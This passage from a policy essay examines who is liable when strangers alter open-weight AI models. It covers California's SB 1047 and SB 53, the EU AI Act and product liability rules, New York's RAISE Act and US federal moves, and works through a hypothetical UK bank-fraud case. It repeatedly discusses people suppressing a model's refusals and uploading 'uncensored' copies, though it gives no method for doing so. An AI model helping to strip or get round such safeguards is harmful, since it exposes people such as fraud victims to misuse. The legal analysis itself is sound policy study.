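California's Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, was the most direct attempt to hold developers responsible for altered models. It covered models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk that a model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

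This duty extended to *derivatives*, which included unmodified copies and copies that other people had fine-tuned. The original developer's duty for a fine-tuned copy ended only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ calculations and cost more than $10 million. The copy then became a new model, and whoever had fine-tuned it became its developer.

For a model just large enough to fall under the Californian bill, this threshold is nearly the same as the EU's, because a third of 10²⁶ is about 3.3 × 10²⁵. In the EU, someone whose modification falls below the threshold has no duties as a provider, and the Act doesn't treat the altered copy as the original developer's product. Under the Californian bill, the original developer's duty to take reasonable care would still have covered the altered copy.

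Opponents argued that nobody can take reasonable care over what strangers do with a file, so the bill would discourage companies from publishing large models. Its supporters could reply that taking reasonable care doesn't mean guaranteeing that no harm will occur. A developer who removed the refusals from its own model, tested what remained and found little danger would have had a good defence even if something later went wrong. The bill also made allowances for open-weight developers, who had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, which put a version of marginal risk into the bill.

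Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly to its reliance on size, since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and the public could get a false sense of security. The open-weight models of 2026 support part of this objection, because several companies have published models that are good at hacking. But his objection was a reason to choose a better test than computing power, and in making it he didn't address who should be responsible for altered copies.

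California's next law, Senate Bill 53, avoided that question by imposing no general duty to prevent harm from altered copies. The law took effect in January 2026 and uses the same figure of 10²⁶ calculations, but most of its duties concern disclosure. Large developers have to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, report on each new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes nearly everyone who alters a model at home. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

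A developer that has published its assessment of what offenders could do with an altered version of its model can't easily claim later that it hadn't considered the possibility.

### Federal promises and a possible ban

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, technology executives and President Trump signed an accord in which AI companies agreed to police themselves. Wright reports that the president described the accord as "morally binding".

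A court can't enforce a moral obligation, and a company that keeps its promise still has no influence over a stranger who alters its model after release. Nvidia is unusual because it publishes open-weight models and is also buying Hugging Face, so its policies could eventually affect hosting too.

In April, some House members attended a demonstration of altered models by a research centre that the Department of Homeland Security supports. Representative Andy Ogles said afterwards that the models were available on "kind of the black market", but WYSU reported that people can get them from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are public websites.

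The most drastic idea came from the administration, which news reports in July 2026 said was considering a ban on the domestic use of Chinese open-weight models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded with an open letter arguing that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. He also argued that models are easier to make safe when many people can examine them. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not. Wright attributes the dispute to commercial rivalry as well as concern about safety, and the companies' choices about endorsing the letter do match their business interests fairly closely.

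Such a ban would prohibit models based on their country of origin. It would mostly affect companies with legal departments, which rarely commit fraud, while offenders could keep their copies or switch to an altered American model. The ban might limit misuse more if it also stopped American hosts from distributing the models, since casual offenders would have to look elsewhere. But American defenders would also lose those models, including the one that Hugging Face itself used to investigate a break-in.

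Chinese guidance takes a softer approach. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites a national standards committee that wants developers and open-source communities to write shared rules, specify prohibited uses, and tell people who download a model about its risks and their duties. The framework treats responsibility for models altered after release as an open question. It also notes that the original licence's restrictions often disappear when people upload altered versions.

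### One fraud under these rules

Suppose a firm spends $300 million and 2 × 10²⁶ calculations on training a general model and publishes the weights under an open-source licence. A stranger suppresses the model's refusals over a weekend and uploads the result to a hosting site, describing it only as "uncensored". The site makes it available. A man in Leeds downloads it, uses it to write messages that appear to come from a bank, and defrauds a dozen pensioners of £40,000.

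The man in Leeds is guilty of fraud, and it makes no difference which model he used or whether he used one at all.

The stranger has probably committed no crime. Under the Fraud Act, prosecutors would have to show that the stranger knew the model was designed for fraud or intended it to be used for fraud, and the word "uncensored" proves neither. The stranger isn't a provider under the AI Act either, because that would require modifying the model with at least a third of its original computing power, or about 6.7 × 10²⁵ calculations. Removing the refusals also may not have contributed to the fraud, because the original model might have written the same messages.

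The site has no clear duty to remove the file. European law protects a host from liability for users' uploads until the host knows they are illegal, and a general model without refusals isn't illegal in itself. A rule like Hugging Face's would apply only if the site concluded that somebody had designed the model for attacks. The Australian rule wouldn't help the pensioners, because it concerns child abuse and terrorism.

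The firm has the most duties, but none of them makes it pay for this fraud. In the EU it must assess and reduce systemic risks, and if it never considered what would happen if someone removed the model's refusals, the Commission could fine it even if no fraud had occurred. If it did this work properly, the fraud doesn't prove a breach. California's Senate Bill 53 would require the firm to publish its approach to catastrophic risks if its revenue were high enough, but a £40,000 loss is far too small to count as a catastrophe. Senate Bill 1047 would have treated the altered copy as a derivative of the firm's model, but the loss would still have been about ten thousand times too small to qualify.

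The EU's new product liability rules probably wouldn't help the pensioners if they sued. From 9 December 2026, the rules treat software as a product, and someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. But the rules exempt free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, which probably describes the stranger's upload. They also compensate people mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so money lost to fraud probably wouldn't qualify. And since Britain has left the EU, victims in Leeds couldn't rely on the rules anyway.

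Changing one fact at a time shows how much depends on the detail.

| Change to the story | Whose position changes |
|---|---|
| The stranger advertises the model for bank scams | The stranger may be guilty under the Fraud Act, and the site has a much stronger reason to remove the file |
| The firm used only 5 × 10²⁴ calculations | The firm loses its systemic-risk duties in the EU, unless the Commission designates the model, and falls outside both Californian laws |
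| The user attacks a power grid and causes $600 million of damage | Under Senate Bill 1047, California could have sued the firm if it had failed to take reasonable care |
| The model makes images, and the stranger trained it on child abuse material | The stranger, and anyone who knowingly keeps a copy, would commit the offence in the British bill |
| The firm keeps the weights closed and sells access | There is no altered copy to host, and the firm can refuse the requests, close the account and keep records for the police |

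In the original version, the firm could have prevented people from removing the refusals only by withholding the weights. No rule described here would have required it to do that merely because somebody might commit an ordinary fraud. Such a rule would apply to almost every capable language model, since nearly all of them can write a convincing fake message from a bank.
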